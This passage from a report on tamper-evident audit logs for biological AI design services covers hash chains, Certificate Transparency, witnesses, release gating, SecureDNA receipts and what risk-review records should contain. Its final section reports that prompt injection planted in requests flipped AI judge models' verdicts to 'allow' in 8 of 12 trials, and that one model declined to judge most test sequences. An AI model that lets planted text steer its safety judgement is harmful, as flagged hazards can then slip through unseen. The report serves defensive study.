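A checkpoint includes the time, but that time comes from the operator's own clock. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses how to show when a file existed if its owner controls the clock. It starts with an outside timestamping service, then offers two remedies for the risk that the service could backdate a file for a friend.

One remedy for a dishonest time-stamping service is to put a hash of the previous certificate into each new one. To insert a false certificate later, the service would have to fit it between certificates that other customers already hold. The other remedy needs no central service. The file's hash selects, in effect at random, several other people who must sign it with the time, so a cheat would need to have corrupted all of them. Surety, a company that grew out of this work, later printed a summary hash every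 week in *The New York Times*, where no one could change it afterwards.

A timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only version. A reviewer could write both an approving and a disapproving risk review in March, have both timestamped, and in June produce whichever was convenient. If readers accept only reviews that are in the log, the reviewer has to log both versions to keep that choice, and a later reviewer can find them there.

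The BioFirewall files whose hashes could not date the test criteria also contain a line stating that the criteria were locked before the results came in, but anyone could have added that line afterwards. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues admit that the line is not independent evidence because it sits inside the file it attests to. For two of the analyses, the history of their code repository shows the criteria appearing before the results, but they class this as internal evidence too.

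Biosecurity forms probably contain similar lines, such as a box marked "risk review completed before release". A tick there is no stronger evidence than BioFirewall's flag. But if Tuesday's countersigned checkpoint covers the risk review and the release first appears under Wednesday's, an auditor can tell that the review was logged first without relying on the tick or the operator's clock.

### The record of Certificate Transparency

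Certificate Transparency (CT), the system of public logs for website certificates, has tested these ideas on a large scale for more than a decade. A certificate is a signed file in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a website. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and Fastly's *Improve CA ops visibility with Cert Transparency* explains that any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, according to Cloudflare, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar forged a certificate for Google's domain and used it to impersonate Gmail. According to the CT project's website, there were more than 500 fake certificates, and attackers used them to intercept traffic from Iran. Google launched the first log in March 2013.

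Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* describes how the system works in practice. The authority submits each new certificate to two or three logs, depending on how long the certificate will be valid. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate, which Chrome requires the operator to do within 24 hours. Chrome rejects certificates that come without these promises. Website owners, or firms working for them, check the logs for certificates the owners never requested.

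A certificate authority issued several certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, where Cloudflare runs an internet address service, apparently by accident, according to Cloudflare's *インターネットの高速性と安全性を維持するために*, the Japanese edition of a 2025 post about web certificates. In its September 2025 incident report, Cloudflare counted twelve, the first from February 2024, and admitted that its own monitoring had missed them. Outsiders found them in the public logs, but the evidence had been there for about a year and a half before anyone raised the alarm.

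Conventional audits have done worse. SSLMate, a certificate-monitoring firm, keeps a timeline of failures by certificate authorities. In one case, a customer obtained two unauthorised certificates for GitHub from WoSign. WoSign knew about them, but its annual audit did not mention the incident, and the public learned of it a year later.

Certificate Transparency logs have failed fairly often. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. One followed a security breach. Most of the others came from ordinary engineering mistakes, and Ayer attributes two to cosmic rays. Four of the failures involved signed checkpoints that contradicted each other, which looks to a reader just like a split view. In one of those cases, the operator had reused the log's key for a test log. In another, which affected two logs, the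 operator had connected a test log to the live system.

Someone reading a log cannot tell a hardware error, such as a flipped bit, from a forgery. According to *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, Chrome therefore treats nearly every log failure as deliberate and requires promises from more than one log so that a single failure does little harm. A biosecurity operator with only one log could lose its reputation over a hardware fault. Ayer recommends that an operator sign and store a checkpoint covering an entry before giving a promise for it, keep the data in plain files instead of a database, and use software that detects reused keys. Ayer estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

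CT logs are also short-lived. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, scheduled its older logs for complete shutdown on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Web certificates expire quickly, so few people will need an old log. A DNA supplier that must keep records for eight years will probably have to move its log to new software at least once. It will then need checkpoints from before and after the move that outsiders can connect.

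Protection against split views has lagged far behind the rest of CT. A browser normally checks the signed promise, not whether the certificate is in the log. CT's designers expected browsers to compare checkpoints with one another, but Educated Guesswork reported no known case of a browser doing so by the end of 2023. Chrome does check a small share of connections against Google's own collection of certificates, but that check requires trusting Google. The 2015 cosigning paper added witness signatures to CT's log software, yet a decade later transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* still listed witnessing as a future feature of a new program for running logs. TrustFabric runs development witnesses, but its page on transparency.dev warns that nobody should rely on them for any reason.

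*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for a replacement, requires an authority to log a certificate in order to issue it. A quorum of outside cosigners then checks that the log has only grown, and the standard form of the certificate includes their signatures. Google has scheduled the first public certificates of this type for early 2027 and plans to open the programme to more authorities later that year (*Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*, 2026). Cloudflare also plans to start issuing them in early 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Chrome and Cloudflare's trial has no third-party witnesses, according to slides on transparency.dev. At the end of 2026, therefore, witnesses still don't generally protect people browsing the web against a split view.

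CT has still exposed serious failures, which led browsers to stop trusting several certificate authorities. Most of that benefit came from publishing the certificates and having people read them. Ayer writes on agwa.name that verifiability matters only if a diverse set of people verify, and that Ayer's own monitor has detected misbehaving logs that others missed. A biosecurity log cannot rely on public scrutiny, because outsiders are not allowed to read its entries. It has far fewer readers, who may never meet, so it needs witnesses more than CT did.

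### A public blockchain or a few named witnesses

An operator could instead post its checkpoints to a public blockchain, a shared log that thousands of computers copy and extend under common rules. No manager or regulator can order a change to it, and it will probably outlast any particular witness. It also shows roughly when each checkpoint was posted, since Bitcoin, for example, adds a block about every ten minutes.

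But a blockchain network accepts any hash that somebody pays to post, without requiring a consistency proof. The protein-design service could post the checkpoints it shows the regulator from one account and those it shows the university from another. To catch this, readers must agree on a single account and check every posting from it. They must also run blockchain software themselves or trust a website to report what the blockchain contains. Meiklejohn and colleagues list reliance on blockchains among the obstacles that have kept earlier protocols out of use.

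Named witnesses check every checkpoint before they sign it, and a court can call them to explain what they signed. But they can collude, give in to pressure or shut down. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, describes transparency logs as a way to make centralised systems accountable. A biosecurity service is centralised however it keeps its log, because its managers decide what to release and its staff write the entries.

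For that reason, a small group of witnesses with different interests seems the better main safeguard. A regulator, a university association, a DNA supplier and a rival AI company would be unlikely to collude. Weekly posts to a blockchain from one agreed account cost little and would remain available even if the witnesses did collude.

Nobody runs such a group for biological AI tools yet. Berke and colleagues consider the technical parts mature, but they identify the lack of a governance structure to operate shared infrastructure as one of the main obstacles. They advise policymakers to commission a process for designing that structure before investing more in the technology.

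## Completeness: showing that no decision was left out

Checkpoints and witnesses can expose a reworded entry, a deletion or a split view in the vaccine team's log, but they cannot detect an override that the manager arranges by telephone and nobody records, or show that a reason the manager recorded is false.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was recorded. It is accurate if its entries match what happened, and complete if it includes every decision that belongs in it. In the vaccine team's case, rewording the override in June damages the log's integrity, inventing a reason in March makes it inaccurate, and the telephone call makes it incomplete.

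Cryptography can reveal changes to the entries in a log. To check that no decision was left out, the reader needs evidence from outside the log of which decisions must have been made, such as a released file or a DNA order. Alternatively, the operator can build its software to block each action until someone has logged the decision behind it.

The operator first has to define what counts as a decision, because nobody can prove that an entry is missing if the rules never required it. For example, whether a manager's call to a reviewer before the risk review, suggesting they be generous, counts as a decision depends on the definition. The easiest definition to enforce covers events that a computer can detect, such as a request arriving, a flag being cleared or a file leaving the system. Each event then requires an entry that names the person responsible.

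### No entry, no release

Gating means that the next step runs only if it receives proof that the decision is durably logged, which means in storage that will survive a crash or a power cut. For the override, the order of events would be:

1. The manager submits the decision and the reason.
2. The log program writes the entry and waits until the disk confirms it.
3. The log program returns a signed receipt that covers the decision, the hash of the design and the entry's number.
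4. The release program checks the signature, checks that the receipt permits a release, and compares the hash with the design it is about to send.
5. The release program logs that it is starting, sends the design, and logs that it has finished.

The order matters because the service may crash partway through. If it crashes between steps 3 and 5, the log contains permission for a release that never happened, which does no harm. If the program sent the design before writing the entry, a crash between the two would leave a release with no record. Step 5 has separate start and finish entries for the same reason. A start entry without a finish entry means that the design may have gone out and that somebody should check whether it did.

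Gating makes an omission harder, but an entry with a false reason still gets a valid receipt. Gating also fails if designs can leave by any route other than the release program. The operator can help prevent this by encrypting held designs and giving the key only to the release program, so that a colleague who copies a file from the disk cannot read it.

### When the log is down

A gate makes the service depend on its log. When the log fails, the operator can stop the service, queue requests, or continue without logging and mark the gap.

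Stopping the service when the log fails is the safest choice for completeness. It suits releases of flagged designs, where a few hours' delay rarely matters much. But it lets anyone who can break the log shut down the service, and after repeated outages, managers will want a way to keep running without the log.

If the service queues requests, it keeps accepting them but releases nothing until the log is working again. Researchers lose less time because the automatic screen can run in the meantime. The queue has to be durable too, or a second failure could erase requests and leave no record of them.

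Continuing to work while the log is down can be justified in an outbreak, when a vaccine team urgently needs a design, or for low-risk requests to a general chatbot that would otherwise have to turn away every biology student. The operator then needs a substitute record, such as paper forms with printed numbers and two signatures. When the log comes back, its first entry should state when the gap began and ended, who allowed work to continue, and how many decisions people made during the gap. Staff then add those decisions to the log, marked as late.

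Witnesses can help expose an invented outage because they know when checkpoints stopped arriving and resumed. If the service reports a six-hour gap but a witness received checkpoints throughout, the outage did not happen as described. A real outage can still hide a decision, so an outside reviewer should look closely at any release made during one. If a service has many more outages than its peers, the reviewer should also ask why.

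### What a durable receipt costs

The clearest measurements of gating come from Beshane's work on RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which starts from a tradeoff between reliable records and fast answers. If a system answers before writing anything to disk, a crash can erase the record, but waiting for the disk delays the user. Logging in the background hides this tradeoff without removing it.

The prototype therefore lets the operator choose between modes. In buffered mode, it hands the record to the operating system and immediately returns a receipt marked "durable: false". In two synchronised modes, it waits until the operating system reports that the record is on the disk, then returns a receipt marked "durable: true". A biosecurity service could set its release program to reject any receipt marked "durable: false".

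Each record gets the next number in a single sequence, and a lock prevents a later record from overtaking an earlier one. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, since skipping the failed number would leave a gap that looks like a deletion. A user whose connection drops can repeat the request and get the original decision and receipt without creating a second record. The prototype refuses any request that reuses an identifier with different contents. In a biosecurity service, that rule would stop someone from getting a harmless design approved and then sending a different one under the same case number.

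After a crash, the prototype discards a half-written record at the end of a file. It does not open the log if any complete record is damaged or any number is missing.

Beshane ran each combination of settings 20 times, with 1,000 measured requests per run. With four workers (parallel threads that submit requests) and 2,048-byte prompts, the results were:

| Mode | Typical delay | Requests per second |
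|---|---|---|
| Decision only, no record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Buffered record and receipt | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Synchronised (data only) | 16 milliseconds | 240 |
| Synchronised (full) | 16 milliseconds | 244 |

Adding workers did not speed up the synchronised modes, because all the workers were waiting for the same lock. Throughput stayed near 243 requests a second with one, four or eight workers, while the typical delay rose from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds. Reopening a log of 100,000 records, checking it and putting it in order took just under a second.

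These figures come from one computer and one simple text-matching rule, so a real service's figures would differ. A record is durable only if the disk has actually stored the data it reports as written, and the record would be lost if the single machine holding it were destroyed. The signer can suppress records until the prototype seals their batch under a signed root. The prototype cannot detect requests that never passed through it, and it does not check the names and times that callers supply.

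Someone outside the operator's organization should therefore hold the receipt, even for an internal override. If the release program attached the receipt to the design, the university would have a copy, and the DNA supplier would also have one once the team placed an order.

### Matching against somebody else's records

Most decisions leave traces in more than one organisation. When the service releases a design, the university receives a file. If the team orders the DNA, the supplier has an order, an invoice and a shipping record. An auditor can compare these records with the service's log.

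Suppose the log lists 40 releases to the university in March, but the university has 41 files from the service. The auditor computes the hash of each file and crosses off those that appear in the log. The remaining file came from a release that nobody recorded. A release in the log with no matching file at the university is less worrying and probably means that somebody deleted a design they didn't need.

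Researchers edit designs before ordering them, which changes the hash. The order a supplier receives will then match nothing in the service's log, even though everyone behaved properly. The edited design needs a record that includes the original's hash. A cross-tool audit trail like that of Berke and colleagues would provide this kind of link.

The comparison's reliability depends on the second party's independence. The vaccine team wanted the design and may be willing to lose the file that shows how they got it. A DNA supplier is a better check on the service because it has its own duty to keep records and would take the blame if it shipped something harmful based on a missing approval.

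### SecureDNA and proof of screening

The same method can check the supplier, if somebody else has a record of what it screened. SecureDNA, a free system that launched in late 2022, comes close to providing one. It compares DNA orders with a database of known hazards without learning what the orders contain. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, reconstructed how it works, partly from its source code:

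1. The supplier's software computes a fingerprint of the sequence and disguises it with a random number that it keeps to itself.
2. Several keyservers, each with a share of one secret key, apply their shares to the disguised value.
3. The supplier's software combines the results and removes the disguise, which leaves the fingerprint as transformed by the secret key.
4. The software sends that value to the hazard database, where every known hazard has been through the same transformation, and the database returns a match or no match.

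The disguise works because the supplier can remove it after the key has been applied. In a toy version, every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. Let the fingerprint be 3, the supplier's random number 4 and the secret key 7:

```
Disguise:         3^4  = 81       remainder 12
Apply the key:    12^7            remainder 16
Remove disguise:  16^3 = 4,096    remainder 2
Check:            3^7  = 2,187    remainder 2
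```

Raising to the power of 3 undoes raising to the power of 4 because the two steps together give the twelfth power (4 × 3 = 12). For these numbers, powers repeat every 11 steps, so the twelfth power is the same as the first. The keyservers received only the number 12, and the supplier never learned the 7. With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trial and error, so the real system uses far larger ones. The supplier and its customer still know what is in the order.

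Ordinarily, the supplier receives an answer but no proof of screening that it could show an auditor. Version 1.1.0 added an optional mode, verifiable screening, in which the supplier also sends a hash of its query. The database returns a signed hash that covers the query's hash, the answer and some metadata. The supplier can keep the signed hash as proof that it screened the order. Sherman and colleagues describe the mode but had not studied it, so for now the case for its security depends on the developers' own work.

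If the mode works as intended, the receipt shows that the holder of the database's key gave this answer to this query. The supplier cannot produce such a receipt alone. It also cannot reuse a "no match" from a harmless order for a different one, because the signature covers the query and the answer together.

The receipt does not show what the supplier did next. The supplier could receive a match and ship the order anyway, or screen one sequence and manufacture another. Sherman and colleagues list this as an inherent limit of the system, because a malicious supplier can synthesise whatever it likes. A "no match" result means only that the sequence was not in the version of the database used for screening.

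Genuine screening receipts don't show whether the supplier also shipped orders it never screened. To find those orders, an auditor has to compare the receipts with records of shipments, such as invoices. If a supplier invoiced 1,000 orders in a month but has receipts for only 990, it has to explain the other ten. Invoices are useful for this comparison because a supplier that hides an invoice must either go unpaid or hide the payment too.

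SecureDNA's servers already hold another set of figures that could be compared. To enforce query limits, the keyservers and the database each keep a separate record of when a supplier's software made a request and how many sequences it contained. Neither record depends on the supplier's honesty. Both count sequences instead of orders, and they file the counts under access tokens. One supplier may have several tokens, so an auditor would need the total across all of them. The system also emails the biosafety officer whenever it processes an exemption token, which leaves a separate trace of exemptions.

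### Keys that cannot leave the device

A receipt from a central database doesn't help if the DNA doesn't come from a central supplier. Benchtop synthesisers make short strands of DNA in the user's own laboratory, and the owner controls the machine, its log and the room it is in. According to *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), by the US think tank IFP, the best enzymatic machine then on sale could reliably make strands of up to 120 letters, and forecasters expected one that could make 5,000 by about 2028.

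Hardware-bound signing is the usual protection against key theft. A chip inside the device generates a private key and signs records with it, but has no function for exporting it. A thief who copies the entire disk gets the old records but cannot sign new ones. Berke and colleagues want biological design tools to work the same way, so that a supplier who receives a sequence can check which machine signed its history.

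The signature shows which device made a record. If the device also checks its software at startup, as IFP recommends, a reader has some assurance that the software was the approved version. But the chip signs whatever that software passes to it. A researcher can enter a false purpose, or load a sequence from another tool and have this one sign it. Suppliers also have to use the chip. SecureDNA advises them to keep their keys in secure hardware where suitable, but Sherman and colleagues note that SecureDNA cannot control whether they do.

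For completeness, a counter inside the chip may be more useful than its signing key. If the counter only goes up and every signature includes its current value, a gap between records 57 and 59 means that record 58 was lost or hidden. The owner can still avoid creating a record by running the machine with its software bypassed.

*Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) describes a preliminary, unbuilt design that combines the chip with a gate. The machine will not run until a regulator has signed a fresh request containing the screening result, the device's identity and a random number used only once. The machine then checks that the sequence it is about to make matches the one in the signed request, and stops if it doesn't. As a by-product, the regulator holds a hashed record of every approved run and doesn't have to rely on the device's own log.

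Some laboratories keep their synthesisers offline. An offline synthesiser that needs no outside approval can block a dangerous sequence, but, as IFP points out, nobody elsewhere will learn that its user has tried ten times. One solution, which SecureDNA has implemented, is to screen the sequence on a connected computer and carry the permission to the synthesiser on a hardware token. The screening service then has a record of the permission, even though the synthesiser never goes online.

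In both arrangements, the outside record covers only what someone authorized the machine to make. If the owner has physically tampered with the machine, it may make something else, and no signature on the request can reveal that. Srimokla and Petrie propose adding seals, and sensors that compare the chemistry with the approved plan, but they still expect well-resourced attackers to get past them.

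Their reagent cartridges would contain chips that sign each use, much like the chips in printer cartridges. An inspector could also compare reagent use with the log. A laboratory that has used enough reagent for 200 runs should have logged about 200, allowing for waste and failed attempts.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) estimates that adding usage logging to the machines now would be orders of magnitude easier than refitting thousands of them later, but it also reports that nobody works full-time on securing them.

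### Numbers, quiet days and planted cases

Some cheaper methods need no special hardware. The simplest is for the service to give each request a sequence number on arrival and send that number to the user. If the vaccine team holds number 413, the log must account for cases 1 to 413, including any that the operator may have wanted to leave out. An auditor can ask a few dozen users for their numbers and look them up in the log. If the service assigned numbers only when it wrote an entry, an unrecorded decision would never receive a number and would leave no gap in the sequence.

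If the log contains no overrides for a week, perhaps there were none, or perhaps the logging program had failed. Regular entries, made even when there is nothing to report, remove some of that doubt. For example, the manager on duty could sign an entry every evening confirming the number of overrides that day, including zero. A dishonest manager would then have to sign a false count to hide an override, which is harder to excuse afterwards than forgetting to write an entry.

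Planted test cases measure how often entries go missing. A tester sends the service harmless requests that its screen ought to flag, keeps a private list, and later checks whether each one appears in the log with a flag and a decision. If the service fails to log a share q of such cases at random, the chance that t tests expose at least one omission is:

`1 − (1 − q)^t`

If one case in ten is missing from the record, 20 tests have an 88% chance of finding at least one omission. If one in a thousand is missing, the chance falls to 2%. Such tests can therefore detect a process that often leaves cases out, but they will probably miss a rare omission made as a favour.

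They are still worth the trouble, because organisations are poor judges of their own processes. IFP recounts that a 2024 US framework asked DNA suppliers only to declare that they screened orders, and that independent testers later found that some suppliers that had declared this did not screen well enough.

### Finding the missing override

In the vaccine team's case, the manager telephones and the colleague releases the design. The colleague might use the service's release program, which logs the release automatically, or might copy the file and send it from a private email account. The available methods do very differently in the two versions:

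| Method | Release program | Private email |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, checkpoints and witnesses | Reveal nothing | Reveal nothing |
| Numbered requests | Reveal nothing, since the case already has a number | Reveal nothing |
| Planted test cases | Miss it, because nobody telephones on a stranger's behalf | Miss it |
| Automatic search for releases without permission | Finds the release that follows a refusal | Finds nothing |
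| Gating | Blocks the release until somebody writes an entry | Has no effect, unless the file is encrypted |
| Daily count of overrides | Forces the manager to sign a false zero | Forces the manager to sign a false zero |
| Matching with the university or supplier | Finds a design with no permission behind it | Finds a design that the log lists as refused |

Gating is the best defence against the first version because it prevents the omission, so nobody has to look for it later. The manager would have to write an override, with a name and a reason that a reviewer could question.

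The operator's own records are nearly useless for detecting the private email. Matching is the method most likely to work, but it can work only if the team orders the DNA from a supplier that asks for the design's history, or if the university keeps the file and shows it to an auditor. If the team only studies the design on a computer and deletes the email, there may be no second record to compare, and the log will still show the refusal as if everyone had respected it.

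## What a record of an approval or risk review should contain

A gate can force the manager to write an entry before a design leaves, but it would accept the single word "approved" as readily as a page of reasoning. Hashes and witnesses also protect an entry regardless of how much it contains. What a later reader can learn from the log therefore depends on what information the operator requires on the form.

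### Entry 4, filled in

The vaccine team's fourth entry was the risk review. Suppose that the team's request is case 413, that the screen flagged the design because it resembles a protein from a restricted virus, and that the reviewer wanted to wait for the university's biosafety committee. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry 4 |
|---|---|
| Case and entry | Case 413, entry 4 |
| Time logged | Monday 9 March 2026, 16:20 |
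| Design | Hash of the file under review |
| Reviewer | R-07 |
| Authority | Review policy 3.2, section 4: may assess flagged designs and recommend an outcome, may not release them |
| Evidence seen | The screen's flag report; the team's purpose, as first submitted; the university's confirmation that the requester works there |
| Evidence missing | Biosafety committee approval, which R-07 asked for on 6 March and had not received |
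| Versions | Review policy 3.2; screen 5.1; hazard list of 2 March |
| AI used in the review | None |
| Possible harm | Someone with other aims could use the design in work on the virus itself |
| Options considered | Release; release with conditions; hold until the committee approves; refuse |
| Recommendation and reasons | Do not release yet. The purpose is plausible, but nobody outside the team has confirmed that the project exists |
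| Dissent | R-11 would release with conditions, because the team has published similar vaccine work (signed separately) |
| Conditions if released | Named team members only; no onward sharing; DNA orders only from a supplier that screens |
| Expiry | 7 June 2026, or earlier if the design or purpose changes |
| Corrects | Nothing |

The case number lets an auditor match this review to the release and the DNA order. The hash identifies the exact file reviewed, because a review of the team's first draft is not evidence about later drafts.

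A name shows who decided, but not whether that person was allowed to. R-07 is allowed to recommend a release but not to make one, so a release based only on R-07's recommendation would break the policy even if the judgement were sound. For the manager's override, entry 6 needs to record a separate source of authority and a few fields that only overrides require.

The evidence field should list what the reviewer saw and what they asked for but never got. It matters most after something has gone wrong, when people know things that the reviewer did not. If the reviewer looked at a web page, the operator should save a copy, because the page may change.

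A record should identify the version of the screening tool that produced any result it cites. For BioFirewall, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues report a detection rate of 72% at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but they measured it with a benchmark classifier that is not part of the released screen. The released screen uses a simpler method and a much smaller protein model. A reviewer who wrote only "BioFirewall, 72% detection" would be attributing the benchmark classifier's result to the released screen.

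The options field records the choices that were considered, which the outcome alone doesn't show. HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023), written by the US health department for DNA suppliers, gives the example of a hobbyist with no institution whose order contains sequences from a plant virus. The supplier offers to fill only the harmless part. The hobbyist then sends a research plan, several published papers and a newspaper clipping, and the supplier fills the whole order. If the supplier had recorded only "filled", nobody could later see that it had considered a smaller order, or why it decided to fill the whole one.

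Reasons should be specific enough for someone to prove them wrong. "Customer seems legitimate" is too vague for that. An auditor can check the claim "Nobody outside the team has confirmed that the project exists", which in this case will turn out to be mistaken.

R-11 signs the dissent separately because R-07 could soften the opposing view when summarising it. Each condition needs a person who will check it, since otherwise it may not be met. The expiry date stops people from treating a cautious approval for one design in March as a general permission by the autumn.

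### Correcting an entry without erasing it

On Thursday 12 March, R-07 discovers that the committee's approval reached a shared mailbox on Monday at 14:05, two hours before the review, so the "evidence missing" field was wrong when R-07 wrote it. The log now has eight entries, and outsiders hold checkpoints that cover all of them.

R-07 leaves entry 4 unchanged and adds a correction as entry 9. The correction records the hash of entry 4, the incorrect field, its old and new text, the reason for the mistake, the name of the person who found it, and whether the new information would have changed the recommendation. In the toy hash chain, adding 25 as the ninth entry produces a ninth hash of 21 and does not change the first eight hashes.

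A correction has to link back to the original entry, because the original can't be edited to link forward. If the software added "see entry 9" to entry 4, the hash of entry 4 would change and every later check would fail. So the program that displays the log has to search for corrections and show them beside the original. Otherwise a hurried reader who opens entry 4 won't know it was corrected.

Keeping both versions matters here because the correction adds the committee's approval, which makes the manager's override on Tuesday look much more reasonable. Entry 9 first appears under Thursday's checkpoint, after the release, so a reader can see that the approval was not in the log when the manager decided. If R-07 had edited entry 4 instead, the manager would appear to have relied on a document that nobody had yet opened.

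If R-07 had later come to a different view of the same evidence, that would be a new risk review with its own date and reasons, rather than a correction.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a similar rule for drug regulation in 1997, 21 CFR Part 11, which covers electronic records and signatures. It requires companies to keep computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of the actions that create, change or delete a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. Companies must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

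Part 11 is a good model for how to record a correction but a weaker one for proving that a record has not been altered. The company runs the software that writes the audit trail, and the rule does not require the company to give outsiders a hash or checkpoint that they could later compare with the trail. In 2003 guidance, the FDA also said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, although companies still had to keep the records required by other drug rules.

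### What managed access asks an operator to judge

Before anyone at the service reviewed the design, somebody had decided that this team could use the tool. Carter and Butchello divide that judgement into two parts, the risk level of the tool and the legitimacy of the user. Their framework sets these requirements:

| Tool's risk level | To download the full model | To use it on the operator's servers |
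|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | None | None |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate user | None |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate user with a reason to use the tool |

For tools above level 1, hosting lowers the requirement by one step, because the operator can watch how people use the tool. The university's confirmation in the vaccine team's case would be about enough for a hosted level 3 tool. At level 4, the service would also need a reason and stronger proof of the user's identity, perhaps from a video call or a government document.

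The tool's level therefore determines how much checking each customer gets. Carter and Butchello's example of level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data. Their example of level 2 is a broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory. They say that new experimental data, an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms could each raise a tool's level. They also say that the field has no established best practice for assigning levels, so two careful people could disagree about the same tool. The operator should record the choice of level as a separate decision, with the name of the person who made it, the reasons and a review date. Otherwise, someone who wanted to admit a doubtful customer could lower the tool's level, and the customer's file would show nothing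 wrong.

User checks range from an automatic test of an email address to a call to a colleague who knows the project. At several points in the framework, reviewers can also accept a "reasonable explanation" when the usual evidence is missing. Carter and Butchello include this flexibility partly because standard tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over newer organisations and researchers in the Global South. But a dishonest applicant would also offer an explanation. Anyone who later doubts the decision can't check it from a ticked box marked "explanation accepted", so the record should contain the explanation itself and the reviewer's reasons for believing it.

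Carter and Butchello want operators to apply "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria". An auditor cannot check consistency from approvals alone, and also needs the refusals to see whether the service rejected one applicant but approved another with equivalent documents.

Keeping detailed files on scientists may make some reluctant to identify themselves. One person whom Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some researchers hesitate to do so because their interests might make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. HHS tells DNA suppliers to focus on professional information and collect personal details only where they need them to establish identity. For most purposes, the log can record that a named staff member checked a passport on a certain day, without keeping a copy.

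Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, assign the vetting to the researcher's own institution, an approach borrowed from banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Researchers apply through their institution, which confirms who they are, vouches for the proposed use and accepts responsibility for the vetting. The company that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust, then screens the outputs and watches for behaviour over time that doesn't fit the declared purpose.

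In one example, a researcher who has declared work on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The screen flags them, a reviewer checks the declared use, and the work continues. If a user who declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes generates similar sequences, the screen flags those too, but the mismatch leads to a more serious review. Because the outcome depends on the declared purpose, a user, or an employee helping them, could hide the mismatch by rewriting the declaration after the flag. The operator should therefore log the declared purpose when the user first states it and record any later change as a new entry.

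Under this arrangement, the university holds its reasons for vouching, and the host holds the flags and the activity log. Each should keep a hash of the other's statement, so that neither can change its own statement later without detection. The university also benefits when its researchers succeed, so it may sign whatever they bring it. Feldman and colleagues accept that an institution cannot see how people use the tool and is not a complete safeguard by itself, so they add monitoring by the host. They also require a human review before the host suspends anyone. The reviewer should fill in the same fields as R-07, because a wrongly suspended scientist will want to know who made the decision and on what evidence.

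### Reviews done by AI

An operator with hundreds of flags a day may use a language model to write the first risk review. The record's fields stay the same, but an auditor can't interview an AI reviewer a year later to find out what information it was given.

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues tested five language models as judges on 200 biological sequences: 100 safe stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless controls. DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 78% of the stand-ins, whereas a DeepSeek model had flagged 0% in an earlier measurement. An operator who relied on the 0% figure would have rejected the model, while one who saw only the 78% figure might have used it.

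Nobody can now establish why the two measurements differ, because the developers did not keep the raw responses and published no individual results for the earlier measurement. They attribute the difference to instability across model versions, which is plausible, but the prompt, the program that turned the model's text into a verdict, or a filter at the company providing the model could also have contributed. In the earlier measurement, such a filter blocked requests to another model, Claude Opus, before they could be scored.

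Even the 78% depends on how one counts missing answers. The developers captured no DeepSeek response for 65 of the 200 sequences. DeepSeek answered for 69 of the stand-ins and flagged 54 of them, which gives the 78%. The rate falls to 54% if missing answers count as "allow", as they effectively would in a service that released everything without a flag. DeepSeek also flagged 12 of the 66 harmless sequences that it answered for.

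The effect is larger for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to judge most of the stand-ins:

| Treatment of refusals to answer | Stand-ins that Opus caught |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| Count them as "allow" | 11 of 100 (11%) |
| Count them as "hazard" | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The third method also counts 18 of the 100 harmless sequences as hazards. All three rows describe the same responses. Newer models have since come out, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model would catch, but the same choice about counting arises with any model that sometimes declines to answer.

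For each review by a language model, the operator should store:

- the provider, the exact model version, the settings and the time;
- the whole prompt, including the instructions, the scoring rules and everything the user wrote;
- the raw output, before any program extracts a verdict;
- the extracted verdict and the version of the program that extracted it;
- if there is no verdict, whether the model declined, the provider blocked the request, the call failed or nobody made it;
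- the person, or the written rule, that acted on the result.

The record should include the original verdict, because running the check again may produce a different one. If the provider does not disclose a fixed version, the entry should include that fact so later readers know the review cannot be repeated.

Keeping the user's full text also helps auditors detect prompt injection, in which a request contains text meant to steer the judge. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues tried this, and with each of the two open-weight models they tested, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-next-80b, the verdict changed from refusing or flagging to "allow" in 8 of 12 trials. If a log held only the word "allow", those cases would look like ordinary approvals. With the full prompt on file, an auditor could find the planted text and search for it in other cases.

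The last item on the list keeps a person responsible for the decision. A model has no authority under the operator's policy, so an entry that names one as the decision-maker leaves the authority field empty. The entry should record whether a person adopted the model's verdict or a manager approved a rule that lets certain verdicts take effect automatically.

### Test results used as evidence

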